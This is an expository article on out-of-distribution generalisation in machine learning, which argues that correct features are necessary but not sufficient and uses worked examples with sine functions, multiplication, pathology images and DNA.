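# Why Correct Features Are Necessary but Not Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

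## What it means to predict outside the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on inputs unlike those in its training data. Most guarantees in machine learning cover a narrower case, in which new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Practice often breaks that arrangement. A hospital adopts a diagnostic model that learned from another hospital's scans, or a forecaster asks about temperatures higher than any on record. One natural remedy is to give the model better features, that is, a description of each input in terms that bear on the answer. Good features turn out to be "necessary but not sufficient", a phrase from the controlled study that Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues published in May 2026 as *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*

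### Distributions and errors

In supervised learning, a learner receives example pairs of an input x and an output y, and returns a function f that predicts y from x. The usual theory assumes that these pairs come independently from one probability distribution, the training distribution P. The function is then used on inputs from a test distribution Q. The test is in-distribution (ID) if Q equals P. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as out-of-distribution (OOD) if Q differs from P in any way.

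A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, for instance the squared difference between prediction and truth. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from the available functions, a function that minimises this average. Most neural-network training is a version of ERM.

Users care about the expected loss over a whole distribution. Under P this is the ID error, which practitioners estimate by testing on held-back examples. Under Q it is the OOD error. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes the OOD error as the ID error plus a term Δ that accounts for the change in distribution. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the empirical risk and the ID error, but it does not bound Δ, and held-back examples from P cannot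 provide an estimate of Δ, however many there are.

### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. More precisely, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*).

Support is a property of the distribution, not of the sample, so an input can be missing from the training set and still lie within the support. In Zhao's example, the task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime p, which gives a table of p² possible questions. A random part of the table is used for training and the rest for testing. Every test question is new to the model, but the distribution has not shifted, because the training set is only missing some entries from the same table.

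Extrapolation means predicting at inputs outside the support of the training data, and interpolation means predicting inside it. Not every OOD test involves extrapolation. If Q differs from P only in how often each kind of input occurs, with more winter days and fewer summer ones, for example, a large enough training sample still holds some evidence about every kind of test input. Outside the support, the sample holds no such evidence, so the model's predictions depend on assumptions built into its design.

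*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses a rival definition, which counts a prediction as interpolation only when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training sample. For points on a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions at any realistic sample size, even when the data actually vary along only a few directions.

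The result is sound, but it makes the word a poor tool for telling hard tests from easy ones. A fresh photograph from the training distribution itself will almost surely land outside the hull, and fresh photographs of that kind are what image models handle best. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) makes the general point that models perform at their best when a new point looks like the product of the same sampling process. It adds that accuracy also tends to be higher close to existing data in a densely sampled region. A definition by support keeps the easy case and the hard case apart. (Some papers also say that a model "interpolates" when its training error is zero, which is a different matter again.)

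### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

A distribution over input-output pairs combines the distribution of inputs, P(x), with the rule that links input to output, P(y|x), and either can change.

In an input shift, usually called covariate shift, P(x) changes while the rule stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a cyclist is the same. In a rule change, or concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes, as when new knowledge moves the boundary of a category. Definitions of covariate shift vary. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* includes the fixed rule in its definition, whereas *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of carbon, water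 and energy between ecosystems and the air, uses the term for any change in the inputs, whether or not the rule also changes.

The claim about correct features concerns input shift, where a single target function f covers all possible inputs but the training data sample only part of its domain. If the rule itself changes, the training outputs are out of date, so even a model that captured the old rule perfectly is wrong, and better features cannot fix it.

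That picture assumes something the training data cannot confirm. Chen and Xia point out that a distribution determines its rule P(y|x) only up to sets of inputs with probability zero. The "training rule" can therefore take any value in a region that the training distribution never reaches, so asking whether the rule changed there means comparing the test rule with something arbitrary. As a remedy, Chen and Xia pair training inputs with test inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the outputs across each pair.

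*FLUXtrapolation* measures input shift by how accurately a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs. To measure rule change, it reweights the test cases so that their inputs resemble the training inputs, then records how much the error still exceeds the error on held-out training data. This only works where the training and test sets both have data, so when the benchmark compares the training and test rules along one variable, the dryness of the air, it keeps only the range that both sets share.

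Assuming that a rule stays the same for truly new inputs is therefore a claim about how the world works. This claim is often safe. For example, the same law relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit whether or not the planet appears in any catalogue. But we are confident of this because of physics, and a list of short orbits alone could not have justified that confidence.

### Feature maps, model classes and heads

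A feature map φ turns a raw input into the coordinates the model works with. The space of those coordinates is called the representation space. A person may write φ as a formula, or a deep network may learn it, in which case φ is everything the network computes before its last stage.

The feature map φ(x) = (sin x, cos x) sends each number to a point on the unit circle, and numbers that differ by 2π land on the same point. If the training inputs fill the interval from −π to π, then x = 7 lies outside their support on the number line, but φ(7) ≈ φ(0.717), which lies within the support of the training data on the circle. Whether a prediction counts as extrapolation therefore depends on the coordinates. This is why the choice of features matters so much for OOD error, and why it makes sense to judge the coverage of the training data in representation space.

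The model class is the set of functions from representation to output that the learner can choose from, such as all linear functions or all functions that a network of a given size can compute. It also affects predictions far from the training data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites protein engineering experiments in which model classes ranging from simple formulas with a few parameters to deep networks varied substantially in how well they generalised far beyond the training distribution.

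The head, or readout, is the last part of a model, the part that training fits on top of the representation. A common design holds φ fixed and trains only a linear head. Aguilar and colleagues also allow for a change of scale on the output side. Their full predictor is

f̂(x) = ψ⁻¹(h(φ(x)))

where h is the function that training selects from the model class and ψ is an invertible map such as the logarithm. With ψ = log, the head predicts log y and the last step converts back to y.

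They define the OOD error as the expected squared difference between f̂ and f under the test distribution. The percentages in their regression results are the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute value of the target, which is easier to read. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 100 per cent.

### Two functions that agree on a window

The difficulty already appears with one input variable and two textbook functions. One function is sin x. The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

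x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

which matches the sine's value and its first nine derivatives at x = 0. Let the training window run from −π to π. There the two functions differ by about 0.0016 (root mean square), which Aguilar and colleagues put at some 0.2 per cent of the sine's own size. On the interval from π to 3π the difference is about 230, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The polynomial's highest power takes over, and nothing bends it back towards zero.

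| x | sin x | Degree-9 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π (edge of the window) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 5π/2 | 1 | 124 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

A learner with data only from the window has no obvious reason to prefer either function. Both are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smooth or simple functions doesn't decide between them. If these were the only two candidates, perfect measurements would distinguish them, because they differ by 0.007 at the edge of the window. But measurements are rarely perfect, and Aguilar and colleagues prove that with enough noise, no test on data from the window can reliably tell such a pair apart.

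A neural network can also represent far more than two candidate functions. The network in the noise-free experiment fitted the sine with an average error of 0.3 per cent inside the window, about as large as the gap between the two functions, but missed by 156 per cent outside it. Someone who knew that the numbers described a swinging pendulum would pick the sine at once, but the data in the window don't include that information.

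### Three conditions

Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions that must hold together before a model can be expected to predict correctly outside its training data:

- The representation must fit the process that generated the data.
- The model class must contain a function that leads from that representation to the right output, at the test inputs as well as the training inputs.
- The training data must cover enough of the representation space to single out that function from the others in the class.

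Correct features satisfy only the first condition. To find out how much the others matter, Aguilar and colleagues built an artificial task with several periodic inputs, for which they knew the exact correct feature map. They then varied the model class, the number of training examples and the amount of noise. Even with the correct map, the model failed outside the training window when there were too few examples for the complexity of the target.

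## The three conditions and why each is needed

Suppose a learner has data from a window and must predict beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues start with a very favourable case, in which only two processes could have produced the data and the learner knows both formulas. The learner only has to identify which process produced the data. Even so, there is a limit to how often any method can be right if it uses only data from the window.

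### A ceiling for every test on the window

Let P₁ and P₂ be the candidates. The learner receives n examples. Each input comes from the training distribution on the window, and each output is the value of the true process at that input plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let the gap ε be the root-mean-square difference between P₁ and P₂ under the training distribution.

A test is any rule that takes the n examples and names one candidate. It may compare training errors, it may cross-validate (fit on part of the data and score on the rest), and it may toss coins. Write p₁ for the probability that the test names P₁ when P₁ is true, and p₂ for the probability that it names P₂ when P₂ is true. Proposition 1 of the paper is the inequality

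min(p₁, p₂) ≤ Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε / σ

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. We judge a test by the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because a test that always chose P₁ would have a perfect p₁ without distinguishing P₁ from P₂. The number t measures the gap ε relative to σ/√n, which is roughly the noise that remains after averaging n examples. If t is zero, the ceiling is one half, so the learner can do no better than chance.

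The proof has three steps.

1. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than their average. It is therefore enough to bound the average of p₁ and p₂, which is the success rate when each candidate is equally likely to be true.

2. Hold the inputs fixed and treat the n outputs as one point in n-dimensional space. If P₁ is true, the point scatters around the centre (P₁(x₁), …, P₁(xₙ)). If P₂ is true, it scatters in the same way around (P₂(x₁), …, P₂(xₙ)). The best possible test names the nearer centre. With the centres a distance S apart, this test errs only when the noise along the line between them exceeds S/2, so its success rate is exactly Φ(S/2σ).

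3. The inputs are random, so S varies from one sample to the next, but the average of S² is nε². The function that turns S² into Φ(S/2σ) is concave: it bends downwards. For such a function the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), which gives Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), or Φ(t/2).

Aguilar and colleagues work through a case with 200 examples, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071. Here t is 14.14 × 0.071 / 0.5, or about 2.01, and Φ(1.004) is 0.842, so no test can exceed 84 per cent accuracy on both candidates. The nearest-centre test reaches this limit if the candidates differ by exactly 0.071 at almost every input. A looser textbook argument, using Pinsker's inequality, gives a bound of ½ + t/4, which is just over 1 here and so places no limit on accuracy.

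By the same formula, raising the ceiling to 95 per cent takes about 540 examples in this case. For the sine and its degree-9 polynomial, whose gap on the window is only 0.0016, it takes about a million at the same noise level.

The bound is almost uninformative when t is large, because Φ(t/2) is then nearly 1. At t = 6 it is 0.9987. The proposition is therefore informative only when n is small compared with σ²/ε², and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their sine and polynomial experiments lie outside that range. Without noise, the proposition gives no useful bound, so it can't explain why the network failed in the noise-free sine experiment, where the problem was that the network could represent too many other functions.

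No amount of data helps in the case of a function that equals sin x up to x = π and then follows the tangent line, π − x. The function has no jump or corner, and it equals the sine inside the window, so ε is zero. The ceiling therefore stays at one half for every sample size and noise level.

### How this differs from "no free lunch"

This argument may be familiar from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. They concern a learning algorithm's error on inputs missing from its training set. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty.

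The two unseen inputs can still be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. If all four are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on these inputs. The general theorem shows that every algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs when the error is averaged uniformly over all possible targets.

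The result depends on the equal weights, under which the labels of six bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe the uniform distribution as, in effect, an assumption that learning is impossible. The textbook survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses performance as an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by all target functions, so an algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the targets it is actually applied to.

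Aguilar and colleagues set their own obstacle apart from this one by asking what removes each.

| Change | No free lunch | Two candidates that nearly agree on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the target is smooth or simple | Removes the obstacle | Leaves it in place |
| Collect data from beyond the window | Leaves it in place | Removes the obstacle |

Smoothness ties the output at an unseen input to the outputs at its neighbours, which is enough to make learning possible inside the window. Smoothness does not distinguish the sine from its equally smooth polynomial, but data from outside the window do, even data from a thin strip just past the edge. In the no-free-lunch setting such data do not help, because the answers are unrelated and each new one gives no information about the rest. The no-free-lunch average is also one half at every sample size n, whereas the ceiling Φ(t/2) rises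 with n whenever ε is above zero.

One qualification to the table is that restricting the functions under consideration leaves Proposition 1 intact only if both candidates survive the restriction. A learner that considers only sums of the form w₁ sin x + w₂ cos x has excluded the polynomial, so it no longer has to choose between the two. Aguilar and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a restriction is a commitment about the process itself, which data from the window cannot justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a compatible view. They argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model class, and that we can only ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible given the class. ERM is a good way to choose a function from a class, but this doesn't show that the class was a good one.

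### When the error outside the window is zero

If the commitment is right and there are enough data to act on it, the obstacle disappears. Aguilar and colleagues state this as a lemma about their full predictor, ψ⁻¹(h(φ(x))), where h comes from the model class M. The lemma has two assumptions.

- Realisability: M contains a function g* such that g*(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)) for every possible input x, inside the window and outside it.
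- Identification: given n noise-free examples from the training distribution, ERM returns g* with probability 1.

The conclusion is that the OOD error is zero, with probability 1, for every test distribution.

To prove this, we apply ψ⁻¹ to both sides of the realisability equation, which gives f(x) = ψ⁻¹(g*(φ(x))) for every x. A predictor that uses g* therefore equals the target everywhere, and by identification the fitted predictor uses g*. Its squared error is then zero at every input, and so is the average of that error under any distribution.

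The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and one could call it a restatement of them. It is still useful in practice because one can check each assumption separately for a given task. When the target is the sine, the feature map is (sin x, cos x) and the heads are linear, w₁ sin x + w₂ cos x, realisability holds because the weights (1, 0) reproduce the sine on the whole number line. Each noise-free example gives one linear equation in the two unknown weights. Two examples therefore determine both weights unless their inputs differ by a multiple of π, which has probability zero for inputs from a continuous distribution. So two measurements inside the window are enough to predict the sine at any distance.

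Identification cannot make up for a lack of realisability. If no function in the model class equals the target everywhere, more data typically bring the fit closer to the best approximation under the training distribution, which may be useless elsewhere.

### What identification asks of the data

The lemma asks for slightly more than it needs. A learner doesn't have to recover g* in full, only its values where the test inputs land in representation space. This leads to a more general condition:

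For any two functions g and g′ in M, if g(φ(x)) = g′(φ(x)) at every training input, then g(φ(x)) = g′(φ(x)) at every test input.

This condition and realisability on the training and test inputs are together sufficient. If the learner returns some g in M that fits noise-free training data exactly, then g agrees with g* at every training input. By the condition, g also agrees with g* at every test input, where g* gives the right answer.

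Without identification, no learner can be correct for every target that the class allows. Suppose that g and g′ agree on all the training inputs but differ by D at some test input, and that either could be the true function. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner that returns one function for each data set makes the same prediction in both, and its error is at least D/2 in at least one of them. The learner may still be correct by luck, so identification is necessary only for a guarantee of correctness.

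Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, use a condition of this kind in a harder setting, where hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the output. They require that any two functions in the class that agree on the support of the training inputs agree everywhere. They also assume that the training distribution determines the true function on that support, and they limit how the test distributions may arise. Under these assumptions, they prove that generalisation beyond the support is possible. They also prove that it is impossible for the class of all continuous functions if the test inputs fill some open region outside the support. In that case, for any function the learner returns and any number, some model with the same training distribution makes the function's worst-case error exceed the best achievable error by at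 least that number.

One class that meets the requirement of Christiansen and colleagues is the set of differentiable functions that continue in a straight line outside the support. Suppose the true function is the sine and the support is the window from −π to π. Data from the window identify a single function in the class, which matches the sine inside the window and follows its tangents past both edges. Identification therefore holds, but realisability fails because the sine itself is not in the class, so the learner extrapolates along the wrong straight lines.

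The idea also applies to models that predict whole distributions of outcomes. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider data from several conditions, such as different environments or treatments. They define extrapolation as the question of when two models that agree on the observed conditions must, given the structure of the model class, also agree on unobserved conditions.

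For a linear head, one can check the condition by hand. Let g and g′ have weight vectors w and w′, with difference d = w − w′. The two heads agree on the training data if d · φ(xᵢ) = 0 for every training input xᵢ. The condition holds at a test input x if d · φ(x) = 0 for every such d, which happens exactly when φ(x) is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The prediction at x is then the same weighted sum of the training outputs.

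Identification is therefore a property of each test input, and the data may fix the answer to one query but not to its neighbour. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a radial chirp, a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Once a model had recovered the exact rule, the training data fixed the answer to 56.3 per cent of the distant queries. Methods that estimate uncertainty from distance to the data marked those queries as the most doubtful. Distance is a poor guide here because whether the data fix a distant answer depends on the class.

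### When the learner's preference does the work

Neural networks often extrapolate correctly even though their model class is far too large for the training data to identify a single function. Training returns one of the many functions that fit the data equally well, and it tends to favour some kinds of function over others, so the prediction is right if it favours the right kind.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, isolated this effect with inputs made of 15 values, each +1 or −1. In one experiment the target was the product x₀x₁. The training set held every possible input except those with x₀ = x₁ = −1. On that training set, every function of the form

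x₀x₁ + Δ(x)(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁)

fits perfectly, whatever Δ is, because one of the two brackets is always zero. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer and a random-features model (a network that keeps random inner weights and fits only the last layer), and averaged the results over ten runs. Both came very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which corresponds to Δ = −1. This is the fitting function of lowest degree, with separate effects for the two variables and no product. At the missing combination it gives −3, whereas the product is +1.

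The models failed because they were biased toward low-degree functions and the target had a higher degree. If the target had been x₀ + x₁ − 1, the training data would have been identical, and the same bias would have led the models to extrapolate perfectly.

A preference of this sort acts as a narrower model class. For fixed training inputs, this class contains every function the learner would return for some set of outputs it can fit exactly. If the learner is deterministic, it returns one function for each set of outputs, so two different functions in the class can't agree on all the training inputs. Identification therefore holds within the class, and the remaining condition is realisability, which requires the class to contain the target. In the experiment with the missing combination, restricted to the two variables that matter, the class for an ideal lowest-degree learner is the set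 of additive functions, which doesn't include the product x₀x₁.

The same reading clarifies an example from Rocha and colleagues, who study ReLU networks, whose outputs are made of straight pieces joined at corners. They reach a similar pair of conditions, which they call representability and observability. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and when trained on an interval that contains the corner at zero, it extends both arms beyond the interval with almost no error. A network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it doesn't produce the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to whether all the target's corners lie inside the training region. Strictly, though, the data don't identify |x| within the full class either, since a network could add another corner beyond the interval without increasing the training error.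 This doesn't happen because training tends not to place corners where there are no data, which gives the right result for |x| but the wrong one for the sawtooth.

A preference is also harder to inspect than a written class, and it can change with the details of training. Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates, and some other architectures, leave more of the higher-degree terms in the learned function. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), a follow-up that covers inputs other than ±1, shows that the preference for low degree can break down once the network's features are no longer small.

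### One small task, failed in every way

A multiplication task is small enough to show every failure by hand. The target is f(a, b) = a × b. The training data are the four noiseless examples in which a and b are each 0 or 1, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The test input is (2, 2), for which the correct output is 4.

With the representation (a, b) and the additive model w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, least squares gives w₀ = −0.25 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, so the prediction at (2, 2) is −0.25 + 1 + 1 = 1.75. The features are right and the data on these cells are as good as they could be, but the model class does not contain multiplication. This failure is at least visible in training, where the model misses every cell by 0.25.

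Now add a product term, giving w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab. The four cells supply four equations:

- (0, 0) gives w₀ = 0.
- (1, 0) gives w₀ + w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0.
- (0, 1) gives w₀ + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0.
- (1, 1) gives w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 1.

The fitted model is ab, and it predicts 4. It is also right at every other pair of numbers, although the data never went above 1. The rule for linear heads leads to the same answer. With features (1, a, b, ab), the vector for (2, 2) is four times the vector for (1, 1), minus twice the vector for (1, 0), minus twice the vector for (0, 1), plus the vector for (0, 0). The prediction is the same combination of the outputs, 4 × 1 − 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 + 0 = 4. (With noisy outputs, those multipliers would enlarge the noise as well.)

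Without the cell (1, 1), ab is zero in all three remaining cells, so w₃ has no effect on the training error and gradient descent never moves it from its starting value. The prediction at (2, 2) is 4w₃, which is 0 if w₃ starts at 0 and 1.2 if it starts at 0.3. More copies of the three cells would not change this, but one example with both a and b different from zero would determine w₃. Even without such an example, the model correctly predicts 0 at (2, 0), because the product term is zero there.

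The additive model now fits the three remaining cells perfectly, with all its weights at zero. It is fully identified and predicts 0 at (2, 2). With one cell removed, training error no longer reveals the flaw in the model class.

Identification can also fail when the training set covers all four cells, if the class is too broad. If we add a term w₄a² to the product model, the data cannot separate it from w₁a, because a² = a when a is 0 or 1. Any w₄ then fits as long as w₁ = −w₄, so the prediction at (2, 2) becomes 4 + 2w₄, which can take any value. The target is still in the class, and the same training set was enough to get the correct prediction with the original product model. Whether a data set has enough coverage therefore depends on the class.

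In the final case, the model trains on all four cells again but sees only the sum s = a + b. The training sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The formula s(s − 1)/2 fits these exactly, but at (2, 2) it gives 6 instead of 4. Other functions of s also fail, because (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have the sum 2 while their products are 1 and 0. Any function of s gives both inputs the same answer, so it must miss at least one product by 0.5 or more. A larger function class can't remove this error, and more data would only add examples where the same s has different outputs.

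| Representation | Model | Training cells | Largest training error | Prediction at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Additive | All four | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| a, b | Additive and product | All four | 0 | 4 (correct) |
| a, b | Additive and product | Without (1, 1) | 0 | 4w₃, undetermined |
| a, b | Additive | Without (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | Additive, product and a² | All four | 0 | 4 + 2w₄, undetermined |
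| a + b | Quadratic in the sum | All four | 0 | 6 |

The lemma has two assumptions but the list has three conditions, because realisability can fail in two ways that need different fixes. With the additive model, some function of (a, b) gives the right answers but the class leaves it out, so the fix is a wider class. With the sum, no function of the representation gives the right answers, so the features have to change. Such a function exists exactly when all inputs with the same representation have the same target value.

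Raw inputs always pass that test, because they merge nothing, yet the network that received raw x could not continue the sine. On raw x, a class broad enough to contain the sine usually contains many other continuations, and the window doesn't determine which is correct. The map (sin x, cos x) adds no information about x, but it allows a class with only two weights to contain the target, and a few examples can determine those weights. Aguilar and colleagues therefore treat correctness as a joint property of the feature map, the output scale and the model class. A regression on a Fourier series, which already has the sines and cosines in its model class, would need no special feature map.

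## What makes a representation correct

A representation must keep every distinction that the target depends on, because a head gives the same answer to any two inputs with the same representation. It must also place the test inputs where the training data and the model class already determine the prediction. In the multiplication task, the sum a + b lost a needed distinction. In the sine task, raw x keeps every distinction but leaves the test inputs in a region where the data determine very little.

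A representation must keep the information needed to predict the target while bringing test inputs closer to training inputs. These requirements conflict, because bringing inputs closer tends to involve discarding information. In the extreme case, a representation that sends every input to a single point makes no test input new, but leaves nothing to predict from. A good representation discards only what the target doesn't depend on. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) bounds the test error using two quantities that roughly match these requirements: the information a representation loses by merging inputs, and the part of the test distribution that the training data fail to cover.

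### Folding and straightening

Folding gives inputs outside the training range the same representation as inputs inside it. For example, the map (sin x, cos x) wraps the number line around a circle. Training inputs from −π to π fill the whole circle, so every test input lands on a point that the training data cover. The model therefore doesn't have to extrapolate, as long as it predicts well between its training points. But folding works only if the target has the same value at all the inputs that the map sends to the same point.

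Straightening leaves the test inputs outside the training range but turns the target into a straight line. For a power law y = axᵝ, taking logarithms gives

log y = log a + β log x

which is linear in log x. Suppose the training inputs run from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10. In natural logarithms, training covers 0 to 0.69 and the test covers 0.69 to 2.30. The test range is still more than twice as long as the training range and lies entirely beyond it. The prediction is right only if the head continues the line, as linear regression does. TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts one column of a table from the others, does not continue it, and Aguilar and colleagues measured an error of 85.4 per cent for it on such a task even with the correct logarithms.

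When the target is a sine, the Fourier map (sin x, cos x) wraps the number line around the circle and makes the target linear in the two coordinates. This is why Aguilar and colleagues could pair the map with almost any model in their sine experiment. They trained a network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free points from −π to π, then tested it from π to 3π. Replacing raw x with the Fourier map cut the error outside the training interval from 155.9 to 0.3 per cent, while the error inside stayed at 0.3 per cent.

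They also gave the task to TabPFN without changing its weights. Its error outside the window was 226.2 per cent when the input was x and 0.1 per cent when the inputs were sin x and cos x. Inside the window the errors were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent respectively, so a user who checked only there would have had little reason to prefer either format.

The success is less surprising once one notices that sin x, the target itself, is one of the features. But the map would work equally well for a wave of any height and starting point, because

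A sin(x + c) = (A cos c) sin x + (A sin c) cos x

and a linear head can learn the two multipliers from the window. The only fact about the target that the map has to supply is its period.

The same map would be wrong for data from the degree-9 polynomial, even though the polynomial almost matches the sine inside the training window. Aguilar and colleagues ran SINDy, a method that fits a formula with few terms, using powers of raw x up to the ninth. Its extrapolation error was 0.0 per cent on the polynomial and more than 9,999 per cent on the sine. Raw x, paired with polynomials, is therefore a correct representation for only one of the two processes.

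Pretraining can favour one of these processes before the user supplies any features. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9 per cent from raw values and 1.0 per cent with Fourier inputs. When the data came from the polynomial, its forecast was still close to the sine, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial.

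### Stained tissue from another hospital

Unlike the sine, the function that separates tumour from normal tissue in an image has no known formula. Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals whose staining methods give the tissue different colours. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network on 60,000 small patches from three of the hospitals and tested it on a fourth. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

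The AUC was 0.998 on new patches from the three training hospitals but 0.754 at the held-out hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.059 over five training runs. Applying Macenko stain normalisation to every image raised the held-out AUC to 0.984 and reduced its standard deviation to 0.001. The method uses a physical law that relates how strongly each pixel absorbs light of each colour to the colours and amounts of the dyes present. It estimates the dye colours in each image, then redraws the image with a standard set of dye colours while keeping the amounts. The standard set came from a single training patch, without any data from the held-out hospital.

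Normalisation removes the exact shade of the dyes, which should not affect the diagnosis, and makes the colours of the new hospital's images similar to those of the old ones. It reduced the distance between the average colour of the held-out patches and the training average from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations. The share of held-out patches in the colour region that holds 95 per cent of training patches rose from 29 to 95 per cent.

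The controls make it clearer which part of the method matters.

| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Standardising each colour channel within each image | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes during training only | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| One fixed random colour change for all images | 0.998 | 0.631 |

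The fixed colour change alters every hospital's images in the same way, so it doesn't reduce the differences between hospitals, and it didn't help. Standardising each channel (subtracting its average over the image and dividing by its standard deviation) worked as well as the method based on dyes, so the experiment gives no evidence that the features have to follow the physics of staining. Both methods adjust each image using its own statistics, which was enough for this task. Random colour changes during training did nearly as well because they widened the range of colours in the training data. All these results come from one held-out hospital, and the ranking could be different for a hospital that differed in something other than colour.

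### Genes in unfamiliar organisms

Another task from Aguilar and colleagues is to predict whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters comes from a protein-coding region. They trained small Transformers on baker's yeast and tested them, with no further training, on five other organisms. The letters G and C make up 38 per cent of the yeast genome, but their share in the other organisms ranges from 19 per cent in the malaria parasite to 65 per cent in the tuberculosis bacterium. A model can easily learn patterns of letter use that hold only in yeast.

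The genetic code is a much better basis for transfer. Coding DNA is made up of three-letter codons, which give the sequence a pattern with a period of three letters. Three codons mean "stop", so they are rare inside a gene when it is read from the correct starting letter. Each of the other codons stands for one amino acid. Aguilar and colleagues built features from the strength of the three-letter pattern, the number of stop codons and the mix of amino acids. They computed the last two for each of the three possible starting letters and sorted the results, so that the features do not depend on where in a codon a stretch of DNA begins.

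With the added features, the AUC rose from the standard Transformer's 0.459, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.750 on the tuberculosis bacterium, and from 0.606 to 0.960 on the malaria parasite. The average over the five new organisms rose from 0.63 to 0.89.

But the features also raised the AUC on held-out yeast DNA, from 0.745 to 0.962. This makes the result harder to interpret than the sine experiment, where both versions fitted the window equally well. The average gain on the new organisms was about 0.25, and roughly 0.22 of that also appears on yeast. The average drop from yeast to the other organisms shrank only from 0.11 to 0.08. With 10,000 training examples, the standard model had not learned the yeast task well, and most of the benefit seems to come from making that task easier. The result is good evidence that knowledge of the genetic code helps, but weaker evidence about extrapolation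 in particular.

### Features that are almost right

In practice, people rarely know the exact map. Aguilar and colleagues measured the cost of small mistakes on their artificial task with periodic inputs. The inputs are d angles θ₁, …, θ_d, and the target is

0.65 × (average of sin θⱼ) + 0.35 × (product of all sin θⱼ)

The training angles run from 0° to 360°. The test adds 360° to every angle, which leaves the correct answers unchanged. The errors below are root-mean-square errors. With two angles, a model that always predicted the average would have an error of 0.369.

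The two-angle experiment replaced the features (sin θ, cos θ) with (sin ωθ, cos ωθ), so ω = 1 gives the correct features. Each setting used 4,096 training examples, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Frequency ω | Error inside the window | Error outside the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 (correct) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
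| 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| 1.25 | 0.206 | 0.575 |
| Raw angles | 0.012 | 0.554 |

Setting the frequency 10 per cent too low multiplies the error outside the window by about 30 but has no detectable effect on the error inside it. If the frequency is 10 per cent too high, the error outside rises by a similar amount, and the error inside also rises clearly. The two functions of a representation explain this difference.

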